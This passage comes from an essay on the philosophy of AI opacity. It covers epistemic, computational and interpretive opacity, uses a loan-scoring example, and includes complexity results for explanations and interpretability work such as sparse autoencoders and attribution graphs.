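Fundamental opacity may still arise in one case, when a network detects an unexpected pattern in new data, because no known procedure leads from its output to a theory of what causes the pattern. Even the demon might be unable to find that theory. But Boge and Grünke point out that science faced this situation long before AI. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for a series of lines in the light given off by hydrogen, and nobody could explain it until quantum theory was developed.

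In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge restates the conclusion that AI adds no new depth of opacity, because all three depths can occur without it. Nothing could be deeper than opacity to everyone at all times, so the claim means that science already had examples of each depth. AI may still change the amount of opacity. Boge also thinks that AI adds a new dimension, since people may not know what a system has learned from its data, in addition to not knowing how it works.

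He also compares AI with measuring instruments, whose makers only partly know how they behave. For instance, after ATLAS received a new innermost detector layer in 2014, physicists had to use collision data to locate its material exactly, down to individual capacitors.

### Difficulty instead of ignorance

Beisbart thinks Humphreys is wrong to start from what a person does not know. In the ordinary sense of the word, something is opaque if it is difficult to know or understand. A lender who has never opened the file with his model's three weights doesn't know them, but he could easily learn them by opening it.

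Knowing every step of a process would not be enough to understand it either. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation, and so has all the knowledge that Humphreys asks for. She knows that one variable is above 1 at one step, and that at the step before it was above 0.8 while two others were above 0.1. But she may not grasp that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong.

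Beisbart therefore proposes that the use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. These scientists have set up the method and just used it for the first time. A method as a whole is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are.

In one study, the climate model HadCM3 predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why the simulation gave this number, because they know the starting conditions and the model's assumptions, and can make a good case that the program solves the equations closely enough. Understanding the result is much harder, because they would have to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would make it 0.32.

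Climate scientists can and do rerun the simulation with different clouds. But Beisbart argues that this takes a lot of computing time, and that people usually learn from it the direction of a change but not its size. In one measurement, a single processor needed about four hours to simulate one month with a low-resolution version of the model. At that rate, simulating 110 years would take more than seven months.

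The argument from computing time doesn't apply to most trained AI models. A bank's computer can rerun a network in a fraction of a second, so a loan officer can find out at once what the output would have been with one fewer late payment. She still can't test every combination of inputs, and she relies on the computer to work out each result. Beisbart leaves open whether a person and a computer working together should count as a single knower.

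On Beisbart's account, the large regression is much less opaque than it is under Humphreys's definition. If one input changes, a person needs only that input's weight to say how the score changes, whereas with the loan network she has to recalculate both hidden units. His account therefore restores some of the linear model's advantage, for much the same reason Räz gives, without treating linear models as the standard.

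The weak point of Beisbart's definition is that it measures difficulty by the average scientist. He reasons that whatever is difficult for competent scientists will also be difficult for laypeople, but the reverse doesn't hold. A logistic regression that every statistician understands may mean nothing to an applicant rejected because of it, yet it would still count as hardly opaque under his definition. He wanted to describe simulations in science, where scientists are the people who matter. A definition for courts or banks would have to be based on what other people find difficult.

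### Symptoms and causes

Beisbart returned to the subject in a 2026 chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* He begins with what working scientists and commentators have said about the opacity of machine learning. They describe difficulty in achieving particular things, such as accurately predicting what a model will do. He compares these difficulties to the symptoms of a disease and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis.

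He answers that Humphreys's notion is only part of the diagnosis. It applies to some forms of machine learning and accounts for some of the difficulties, but there are other causes. One is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. An engineer can describe a car engine in terms of fuel, pistons and valves without following each molecule of petrol. For a large network, researchers may have only the equivalent of the molecule-level description.

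The loan network is a small example that supports his view, since it is hard to interpret even for a person who knows all of its steps. Boge likewise notes that even in a small network that people could inspect, it isn't clear at first what each unit contributes.

Beisbart thinks researchers could clean up the terminology either by using "opacity" as an umbrella term for all these difficulties or by reserving it for the specific problem that does most to explain them. The drawback of an umbrella term is that calling a model opaque doesn't indicate what would help. A smaller model might help people who can't follow the steps because there are too many, but it might not help people who lack a good description of the parts.

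A narrow term would be more informative, but Beisbart himself warned in 2021 that people who define opacity narrowly tend to slip back into the everyday meaning. He gave the example of a philosopher who listed Humphreys's notion as one kind of opacity and then added another, in which a simulation draws on so many fields that no single expert understands it. Using the umbrella term and naming the particular difficulty each time seems more likely to last in practice.

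### Trusting a process that nobody can survey

People believe a digital thermometer without knowing how it works, and they have good reason to if it is usually right. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Durán and Formanek apply this view to simulations and call their account computational reliabilism. On this account, a person is justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even if the simulation is essentially opaque to her. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, note that the account can be extended to machine learning.

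Being reliable involves more than a record of correct answers. The evidence for it can include:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results fit the world;
- robustness analyses, which check whether a result survives changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successful and failed uses of similar methods;
- the knowledge of experts.

Physics has a precedent for using opaque processes. Another post on Crooked Timber (2026) points out that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from many random trials, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice.

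The most serious difficulty is establishing how far the reliability extends. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, observe that models that are very accurate under training conditions can fail unexpectedly in use. Buijsman and Durán discuss a neural network that replaced part of a climate model. It did well in tests but failed when sea surfaces were more than 4 degrees warmer than those in its training, a serious limitation in a tool for studying climate change. The philosopher Kawamleh attributes this failure to the network not representing physical processes. Equations for how warm air rises still constrain a model in a hotter world, whereas correlations in old data may not.

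Buijsman and Durán admit that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how to combine the kinds of evidence, or for which cases a model is reliable. They say researchers have to work this out case by case. Sometimes researchers can do so without looking inside the model. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is accurate for almost all of them, and one explanation is that the collection of known shapes for the basic units of proteins was already nearly complete. Biologists can know this about the data without understanding the network. The hospital model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was a harder case, because an expert would have had to think of asthma before she could test for the error, and reading the model, if it had been readable, might have prompted her to think of it.

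Symons and Alvarado argue that trust in a simulation should rest on stronger grounds, namely empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory, and that without these it risks becoming "unmoored speculation". Buijsman and Durán reply that it is unclear what such grounding requires. The reply is partly right, because evidence and good engineering are hard to distinguish from the tests that computational reliabilism already includes. The demand for established theory does differ from those tests, and it would be hard to meet with a neural network trained only on data.

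Boge and Grünke doubt that reliability alone can justify a belief. They hold that some competent person must be able to explain why the method is reliable, which requires understanding a good deal about it. Anyone who thinks a child is justified in believing a thermometer would not be persuaded, but the requirement suits science better, because researchers have to defend their results to each other. In a large collaboration, different experts may be able to defend different parts of the work.

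Beisbart objects that Durán and Formanek define opacity in terms of whether a simulation follows correctly from its assumptions, but propose to remedy it by testing whether the results match the world. Results can match the world even when the simulation doesn't follow correctly from its assumptions. For example, a program with a coding error and a false assumption could match past temperatures because the two mistakes cancel out.

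Even if computational reliabilism can be defended against these objections, it doesn't make opaque processes transparent. Durán describes it as a way to "circumvent" opacity. A lender with a large, well-tested network could be fully justified in believing that an applicant has a 71 percent chance of repaying, even though neither the lender nor the applicant would know why the estimate is 71 percent rather than 80.

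## Computational opacity: when questions about a model are too costly to answer

A lender who wonders why his network's estimate is 71 percent can at least read its eleven numbers and try other inputs. Suppose every lender had to publish its full model, and anyone could run it as often as they liked. Nothing would be secret, and people who couldn't follow all the steps could leave them to a computer. Some questions about the models would still be unanswerable in practice because they require more calculation than any computer can do, a problem called computational opacity.

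The amount of computation needed to answer a question about a model depends heavily on the question. Calculating the result for one applicant is quick, whether the model is a regression, a decision tree or a neural network. Finding out which facts about the applicant determined that result can require comparing the applicant with an enormous number of hypothetical ones.

### Three questions about a scoring system

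Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose a formal test of the usual ranking of models. They count a type of model as more interpretable if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its individual decisions. To keep the mathematics simple, they consider models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. A lender's scoring system could look like this:

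| If the applicant... | Points |
|---|---|
| has a steady job | 6 |
| has repaid an earlier loan | 5 |
| owns a home | 4 |
| has savings | 3 |
| has lived at one address for two years | 2 |

The lender approves anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant who has savings and a long-standing address, but nothing else on the list, gets 5 points and a refusal. Barceló and colleagues define three main questions that one could ask about such a case:

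- **Minimum change required.** What is the smallest number of answers that would have to be different for the decision to change? Here it is one, since a steady job would bring her to 11 points.
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of her answers that settles the decision, whatever the others are? Here it is two. Without a job or an earlier loan, nobody can get more than 9 points. Neither fact is enough alone, because someone without a job can still reach 14.
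- **Counting completions.** If only some answers are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? If the lender knows only that she has no steady job, there are 16 ways to fill in the other four answers, and 4 of them lead to approval. If all 16 are equally likely, her chance is 25 percent.

Sorting the answers by points solves the first two problems for any scoring system. To overturn a refusal with the fewest changes, a computer changes the answers that would add the most points. To find the smallest sufficient reason for the refusal, it collects the answers that lost her the most points, until she could not reach 10 whatever her other answers were.

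Sorting doesn't help with counting. An applicant without a job gets 14 points if her other four answers are all yes, so she can lose up to 4 points and still pass. The computer has to count the sets of answers worth 4 points or less, which are the empty set, the address, the savings and the home. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one counts the sets of objects that fit into a bag with a weight limit. Each additional unknown answer doubles the number of sets to check. A computer that checks a billion sets per second would need 13 days for 50 unknown answers and about 40 trillion years for 100.

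### What the proofs establish

Checking every set is the most obvious method, but a faster one might exist. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the power is two, for example, twice as many inputs take four times as long. Computer scientists generally treat such problems as manageable.

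A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. For instance, to refute the claim that two of an applicant's answers settle the decision, someone need only produce another applicant with the same two answers and a different result.

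Two other classes of problems are probably even harder. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, not just determining whether one exists.

Barceló and colleagues determined the class of each question for three types of model, along with the easier task of checking a sufficient reason that someone has already proposed:

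| Question | Binary decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. The kind in the table never tests the same variable twice on one path. Ordinary decision trees are a special case of this kind, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for them too.

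Networks are the hardest type in three rows and tie with linear classifiers in the fourth. This is because a network can compute any logical formula. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a hidden unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, and one that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A programmer can combine such units to turn a logical puzzle into a network. One NP-complete puzzle is to place as few guards as possible at a town's junctions so that every street has a guard at one end or both. The matching network has one input per junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there, and it outputs 1 if every street has a guard. Starting with no guards, the smallest change to the inputs that flips the output from 0 to 1 is the solution to the puzzle. A method that quickly found the smallest change for every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

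Neither of the simple types is easier than the other on every question. Counting is easy with a tree, because each leaf covers a known number of possible applicants and a computer only has to add up the leaves that lead to approval. An applicant's path through the tree always provides a sufficient reason for the decision, but finding the smallest one is hard. Suppose a tree first checks whether an applicant has a job, then checks everyone's savings, and approves exactly those who have savings. An applicant's path includes both checks, but her savings alone settle the decision. In a large tree, the smallest reason may depend on many branches together, and the number of sets of answers to try grows exponentially with the number of questions.

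For linear classifiers, finding reasons is computationally easy and counting is hard, while the opposite is true of decision trees. The results support the usual view that networks are harder to explain, but they don't support treating linear models and trees as a single standard of transparency. Räz reached a similar conclusion by considering what people can grasp about each kind of function.

The hard entry for linear classifiers is also less serious than it looks. If the points are small whole numbers, many sets of answers have the same total, and a computer needs only a table of how many sets reach each total. With 100 answers worth up to 10 points each, the table has at most 1,001 entries and takes about 100,000 additions to fill in, whereas checking every set would take 40 trillion years. Counting is hard only if the points are numbers so long that nearly every set has its own total.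 Even then, Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently estimate the count to any desired precision. Neither shortcut works for networks in general, unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false.

They also show that, under a further unproved assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, at least if the weights have limited precision.

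### One decision or the whole model

A refused applicant asks about her own case, but a regulator may want to know whether a fact ever matters to anyone's. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extend the analysis to such global questions. They call a set of inputs globally sufficient if it settles the decision for every possible applicant, which means that the remaining inputs never make a difference. The costs of finding the smallest sufficient set are:

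| Smallest set that settles... | Binary decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| one applicant's decision | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| every applicant's decision | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for the model as a whole than for a single applicant. One applicant can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no input can be dropped, and a computer may have to search through them for the smallest. The model as a whole has only one such set, which consists of every input that can change the output. A computer can therefore test each input separately, and with a tree it can do so by comparing pairs of leaves.

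With a linear classifier, the global question is harder. A lender might give 6 points for a steady job, 4 for an earlier loan, 2 for savings and 1 for being a man, and approve anyone with at least 8. Being a man could change a decision only if the other points added up to exactly 7, which is impossible because 6, 4 and 2 are all even. A regulator who saw the weight for sex would probably conclude that sex affects some decisions, although it never does.

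In this example, a glance at the even numbers is enough. With a hundred inputs and long weights, someone would have to find out whether any combination of answers falls in the narrow gap where one more input would tip the balance. That is a form of another well-known hard problem, subset sum. (For small whole numbers, a table of totals again gives the answer quickly.)

This question is in the same complexity class for linear classifiers as for networks. Bassan and colleagues observe that hidden layers make it harder to find sufficient reasons for single decisions, but don't move the global versions of the problem into a harder class. Being able to read each weight separately makes a linear model convenient for the applicant, but it is of limited use to this regulator.

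### Combinations of simple models

A forest of decision trees is hard for a person to take in, even though each tree is readable. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that forests are also hard for computers to analyse. Finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, or the smallest set of features sufficient to guarantee it, is harder for a forest than for a single tree, and making every tree tiny doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the number of trees makes several kinds of explanation efficient to compute.

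Combining just two linear models is enough to make such questions intractable. For example, suppose one model requires at least 7 points, the other allows at most 7, and a loan needs approval from both. Only applicants with exactly 7 points get one. To find out whether a refused applicant could ever qualify, a computer has to determine whether any set of answers adds up to exactly 7, which is the subset-sum problem again.

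Bassan and colleagues also report how hard it is to compute Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time. Even if the inputs are statistically independent, computing Shapley values exactly takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is #P-complete for a linear classifier.

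Some questions about rule lists are also hard to compute. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) strengthens an earlier proof that, for lists and sets of rules, it is hard to find a change that would reverse a decision, even when only a few answers need to change. The applicant who wonders what to do about rule 12 of a long list may therefore be unable to find out quickly, even with a computer.

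Researchers have classified the computational difficulty of only some questions about models. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews work on explanations of what would or would not have changed a decision. It reports that the difficulty of computing these explanations varies greatly with the model and the kind of explanation, and is unknown in many cases.

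### How much the proofs say about real models

These results all describe the hardest cases within a type of model. If a problem is NP-complete for networks, some networks are presumably very hard to explain, but a particular bank's network may be easy. Small models are easy because a computer can check every possible input. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow about a million different applicants, and a computer can run a small network on all of them in seconds. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on worst cases, and they would like to see work on what makes models hard to explain in practice.

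Comparing models by type also leaves out how large a model has to be to do a given job. A lender who approves anyone with at least 51 favourable answers out of 101 can use a linear classifier with 101 equal weights. A decision tree for the same rule would need more than two quadrillion leaves, because no path can end until 51 answers agree, so each leaf covers at most one in 2⁵¹ of the possible applicants. Counting completions takes polynomial time in the size of the tree, but this tree would be too large to store.

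Another objection is that the definitions are unrealistic. Counting completions gives equal weight to every combination of answers, including ones that rarely occur, such as a homeowner with no fixed address. Sufficient reasons must hold without exception, which critics say makes them too long to be informative. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies a looser version, in which the chosen answers only have to preserve the decision with a given probability, such as 95 percent.

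Loosening the definition of a sufficient reason doesn't always make one easier to find. Finding a strict sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped takes polynomial time for a decision tree, but finding a probabilistic one for a single decision is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP). This is partly because knowing more about an applicant can make the decision less certain, although extra information never has this effect when averaged over all applicants. Bassan and colleagues show that a computer can therefore take polynomial time to find a global version, which is a set of inputs that usually settles the model's decisions across all applicants. This holds even for a neural network if the probabilities are calculated from a fixed set of cases. The question can therefore be easier to answer for a large network's decisions overall than for one decision by a readable tree.

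The most important limit is that a person may not understand an answer even if finding it takes little computation. An applicant learns nothing useful from a reason such as "component 7", for example. A reason that took a month to find may still be as plain as "no job and no earlier loan". Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how well a formal notion of interpretability matches common beliefs about a subjective one, and they don't claim to have found the right definition. They also accept that the ranking depends on which questions they chose.

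Still, the formal notion identifies a barrier that Humphreys's definition of opacity does not distinguish from others. Someone could know every weight of a network, and how each step of a prediction works, without being able to find the smallest change that would get an applicant her loan. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a formal language for asking questions about classifiers, proves that for suitable types of model a computer can efficiently check whether a proposed explanation is correct, but that finding one can be much harder, even for decision trees. A lender could therefore be able to verify an explanation that somebody else proposes without being able to find the best one itself.

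### How a model came to have its weights

Søgaard (2023) calls a trained model inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why it gives the outputs it does for its inputs, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. In his view, any model, even a decision tree, is inference-opaque if it is large enough. Training-opacity arises from learning in many small steps whose outcome depends on the order of the training examples.

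Even a model with one weight, which anyone could read, can be training-opaque in this sense. Suppose the weight is the predicted chance that any borrower will repay. It starts at 0 and, after each past loan, moves halfway towards the result, which is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. A repaid loan followed by a default moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. With millions of loans and no record of their order, nobody could reconstruct how the weight reached its final value.

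A least-squares regression avoids the problem because a formula, w = C⁻¹R, gives the best weights directly from the correlations in the data. There are no starting weights, and the order of the loans doesn't matter. The analyst can also work out what the weights would have been without a particular borrower. With a network, the only sure way to find out is to retrain it without that borrower, from the same starting weights and with the loans in the same order. For a large language model such as Kimi K2, each such question would require repeating the whole training run.

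Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, examine why network training is so hard to understand. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training and of the surprising effects that appear along the way. They point out that even the designers, who have full access to the process, lack this understanding, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. They doubt that computational complexity is the right tool here and draw instead on the study of complex natural systems, such as the weather and animal populations. They identify three properties that these systems share with network training.

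A small difference in starting point can grow large, as it does in a formula that biologists use for population sizes. Each generation's size, as a fraction of the maximum, is 4x(1 − x), where x is the size of the previous generation. After ten generations, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.53, and one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. In neural networks, the method for drawing the random starting weights matters more than their exact values. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which changing one setting of this method determined whether training settled on a solution at all, and others in which the error on new cases differed by up to 12 percent.

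Training involves feedback, because the direction in which a training step changes one weight depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics instead, with the usual risks, such as designing experiments that favour the hoped-for result.

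The result of training can depend on the order of the training examples as well as their content. In one experiment, a shape-recognition network's accuracy on new images depended on whether, and for how long, it was trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes. In another, an invisible change to a single training image reversed a model's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

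In natural science, such properties are a problem partly because scientists can't measure a system exactly. Stein and Raidl accept that this limit doesn't apply to networks, since the training program is a perfect description of the process. But researchers lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate roughly what will happen without running the program.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories about transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with what small transformers and leading language models could do. No theory's predictions fully matched the results for either group. Sometimes a theory made a correct prediction for the wrong reason. For example, several theories predict that transformers will struggle with parity, the task of determining whether the number of ones in a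 sequence is odd or even, because the task exceeds what the architecture can express. The small transformers did fail, but they failed even on their training data, which suggests that the training procedure was the obstacle.

### Whether some of this opacity is permanent

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. The three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would produce a different kind of learning. They suspect that, apart from building interpretable models from the start, the search for ways to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream".

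But a process can have these properties without being opaque. Linear regression, for example, has feedback if the analyst trains it in small steps instead of using the formula. The model for the lender's northern branch, from the section on regression weights, has this year's and last year's income as inputs. Each training step adds half of R − Cw to the weights, so each weight's change depends on the other weight. Starting from zero, the weights are 0.25 and 0.20 after one step and 0.285 and 0.188 after two. They end up at 0.737 and −0.263.

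An analyst can predict this entire course. At each step, the sum of the two weights covers 95 percent of its remaining distance to the final value, and the difference between them covers 5 percent, so the weight on last year's income will stay positive for 12 steps and turn negative at the 13th. The starting weights don't affect the final result, because their influence shrinks at the same rates. Regressions, like networks, can be sensitive to data, since slightly different correlations gave the northern and southern branches very different regressions. The regression's training is transparent because the rule for each step stays the same throughout. In a network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the current values of the others, and hidden units switch on and off during training.

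This difference explains why network training is harder to understand, but not why it should remain so. The experiments on starting weights are encouraging because the same researchers also derived mathematical rules for choosing starting weights so that signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the layers. These rules became standard practice. A coarser level of understanding may also be enough. Ecologists can't follow every hunt, but they have equations for how predator and prey numbers rise and fall together. Stein and Raidl use this example and recommend looking for a suitable level of detail in networks, which fits poorly with the remark about a pipe dream.

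They also claim that learning opacity is not due to human cognitive limits. This is hard to reconcile with their idea of pragmatic understanding, because how much someone can anticipate without exact calculation depends on the person. An experienced engineer foresees more than a beginner. Their best evidence supports a more modest claim, that full access to the training process is not currently enough for anyone to understand it.

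Permanent learning opacity would not make the trained model permanently opaque either. Two networks with identical weights give the same answers and are equally easy or hard to read, even if one learned its weights from years of data and the other got them by chance. A claim about irreducible opacity in trained models needs a separate argument, and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers one. It derives a trade-off among the complexity of the environment, the system's performance, and an explanation's complete faithfulness and its interpretability. One of its tools is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Roughly, if a system does well in a complicated world, its behaviour is complicated too, and no short explanation can reproduce all of it. But few people need an explanation of everything a system does. If a refused applicant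 wants to know the smallest change that would get her the loan, the answer may fit in one sentence, even if the shortest complete description of the model is enormously long.

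## Interpretive opacity: what a model's parts mean and what they say about the world

Interpretive opacity is the problem that no one can say what a model's parts or inferences mean. The applicant whom the loan network refused could be given the short and accurate answer "Unit B was too high in your case," but she would learn nothing from it without knowing what unit B means. The problem can remain even after the owner has published the model, a reader has followed every step, and someone has used a computer to answer every question about the outputs.

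### Contents and inferences

Facchini and Termine call this problem semantic opacity and describe two forms. Content opacity occurs when the format of a model's stored information keeps people from grasping what the information is about. Inferential opacity occurs when people can't restate the model's steps from input to output as reasoning that makes sense to them.

Both forms can arise in three ways. A hidden unit may have no agreed interpretation. A rule about the "debt service coverage ratio" has an agreed interpretation, but an applicant without training in finance doesn't know it. If the lender tells her that she lives in "risk band C", she may understand this and still lack the kind of meaning she needs, such as a fact about herself that she could change.

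Rule systems do well by this standard. They store strings of symbols, and a semantics in the style of the logician Alfred Tarski assigns each symbol the thing it stands for. The symbol "late payments" stands for late payments, so a rule that contains it is a statement about them. Facchini and Termine argue that a neural network's parameters have no such standard interpretation, only an instrumental meaning as the values that minimize prediction error.

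Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, later called the problem in neural networks "representational opacity". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports Humphreys's two reasons for it. A network's representations are implicit, meaning that people must infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. They are also distributed, with many units helping to represent each feature and each unit helping to represent many features. Most scientific models instead use local representations, with one variable for each aspect of the phenomenon.

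A psychiatrist who measures the thickness of the cortex in brain scans and uses it as a model's input, for example, can say what that input means. But a network that builds its own features from the scans' pixels may use quantities that mean nothing to a psychiatrist. Humphreys and Alvarado asked whether some of these representations might be permanently unknowable because they match no human concept. That would be a stronger form of opacity than content opacity, which researchers could remove by finding the right interpretation.

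### What the words in a rule contribute

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who described R1) warned colleagues not to be fooled by the names in their own programs. Calling a procedure UNDERSTAND does not show that it understands anything. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still tell what it had to do with understanding.

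The lender's first rule, "If there are four or more late payments, refuse", fails this test. Rewritten as "If G1 is at least 4, do G2", it has the same effect on every applicant, but no reader could tell what it is about. The program doesn't use the English words. They are there so that a reader knows what G1 stands for, and they are accurate only as long as clerks and databases use G1 to count late payments. If the bank's software started adding a late payment whenever its own server delayed a transfer, the rule's meaning would change even though its wording stayed the same.

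A rule's meaning therefore comes from people, as a network's would. But rule systems still have two advantages. The people who write them choose symbols that each stand for one thing, so a reader has a specific claim to check against the database. Each step of the reasoning is also true or false, whereas the 0.3 that unit A outputs in the loan network is neither until someone says what it measures. If the applicant has had four late payments and the rule correctly states the lender's policy, then it is also true that the lender will refuse her.

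Linear regression falls between the two. Each weight has a meaning because its input has one and the formula keeps the inputs separate. Yet the weights, like a network's, are the values that minimise prediction error, so being chosen this way doesn't make a number meaningless. But the regression's steps are numerical calculations, and a subtotal of 78 points after two of the three inputs doesn't describe anyone. By Facchini and Termine's own account, then, the baseline models differ from each other in interpretive opacity.

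### Why one unit can serve several concepts

The loan network shows how naming a model's parts can fail. Unit B goes up with debt and late payments and down with income, so "financial strain" would be a reasonable label. Unit A is harder to name. It goes up with income and down with debt, which suggests "money to spare", but a late payment raises it as much as an extra $6,667 of income does, so that label is wrong or at least incomplete.

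Larger networks often use their units for several concepts at once, which researchers call superposition. A network with two units can represent three concepts if it gives each one a direction, meaning a pair of values for the two units:

legal text: (1, 0)

French: (−0.5, 0.87)

computer code: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the two units' values by the concept's own pair and adding the results. For a French text, this gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, and a hidden unit that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the false readings. A French legal text produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), which gives a reading of 0.5 for both concepts, weaker but still correct. If all three concepts occur together, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

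The arrangement is useful when there are many concepts but few occur at the same time, as in ordinary text. It also makes single units uninterpretable. The first unit has the same value for French as for computer code, so nobody could guess from it alone what the network distinguishes.

Researchers try to recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which learns to rewrite the units' values as a sum of a few "features" from a large stock. Its training minimises

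reconstruction error + C × total strength of the active features

The second term pushes the autoencoder to represent each text with as few active features as possible. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Given the values (−0.5, 0.87), a good autoencoder for the example would activate only one feature, which responds to French.

The names are open to McDermott's objection, because a feature that responds to French texts in a sample may be responding to something else those texts share. But researchers can go beyond reading examples by changing the feature and observing what the network does.

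### A worked case

An attribution graph combines such features into an account of one answer. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much each one contributed to the next. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model from readable features and added "error nodes" for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.

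One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker route ran directly from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. The researchers tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features, the model stopped answering "Austin". When they put in features for California, taken from another prompt, it answered "Sacramento".

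The test gives better evidence for the label than a rule gives for the names it uses. If the features had responded only to the word "Dallas", swapping them should not have made the model produce the capital of California. But the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a fraction of what the model did.

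More recent work looks for the parts of a model that correspond to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which identifies the internal patterns that a language model is poised to put into words. The researchers call these patterns the J-space. The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output of a function responds to a small change in each input.

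According to Anthropic's summary, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. The pattern therefore works somewhat like a symbol in a rule system, which many rules can use for different purposes. Such patterns also affect what the model can do. When the J-space was blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the summary calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

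The same experiment shows that fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space, so someone who used the lens would miss most of what the model does. Because the lens looks for patterns close to words, it is also unlikely to find the representations that worried Humphreys, which match no human concept. Most of the evidence comes from the company that built the model, although Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

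### When several readings fit

A successful reading may not be the only one. The pair (0.5, 0.87) in the two-unit example could mean "French" plus "legal text", each at strength 1, or, if the autoencoder has room for a fourth feature, "French law" at strength 1. Both readings reconstruct the units' values exactly, but the total strength is 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so the penalty favours the second. Whether the network "has" a concept of French law therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers allowed.

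In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied the problem in networks that computed simple logical functions and were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found that several subnetworks reproduced the same behaviour, that one subnetwork could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm passed the usual tests of whether it matched the network's internal values. Nobody knows how far these findings carry over to large models, which have too many candidates to list.

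Sometimes two readings describe the same thing in different ways. Language models have to keep track of their position in a document, and researchers found in 2025 that they could describe one model's record of position either as a family of separate features or as a single curve. The readings "French law" and "French plus legal text" differ more seriously, because they lead to different predictions about what will happen if a researcher suppresses the feature for French.

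Rules can be ambiguous too, but a researcher can ask whoever wrote a rule what they meant by it, as Clancey did with MYCIN's rules. No one intended a hidden unit to mean anything, so researchers can choose between readings of it only by experiment, and more than one reading may fit the results of every experiment anyone has thought of.

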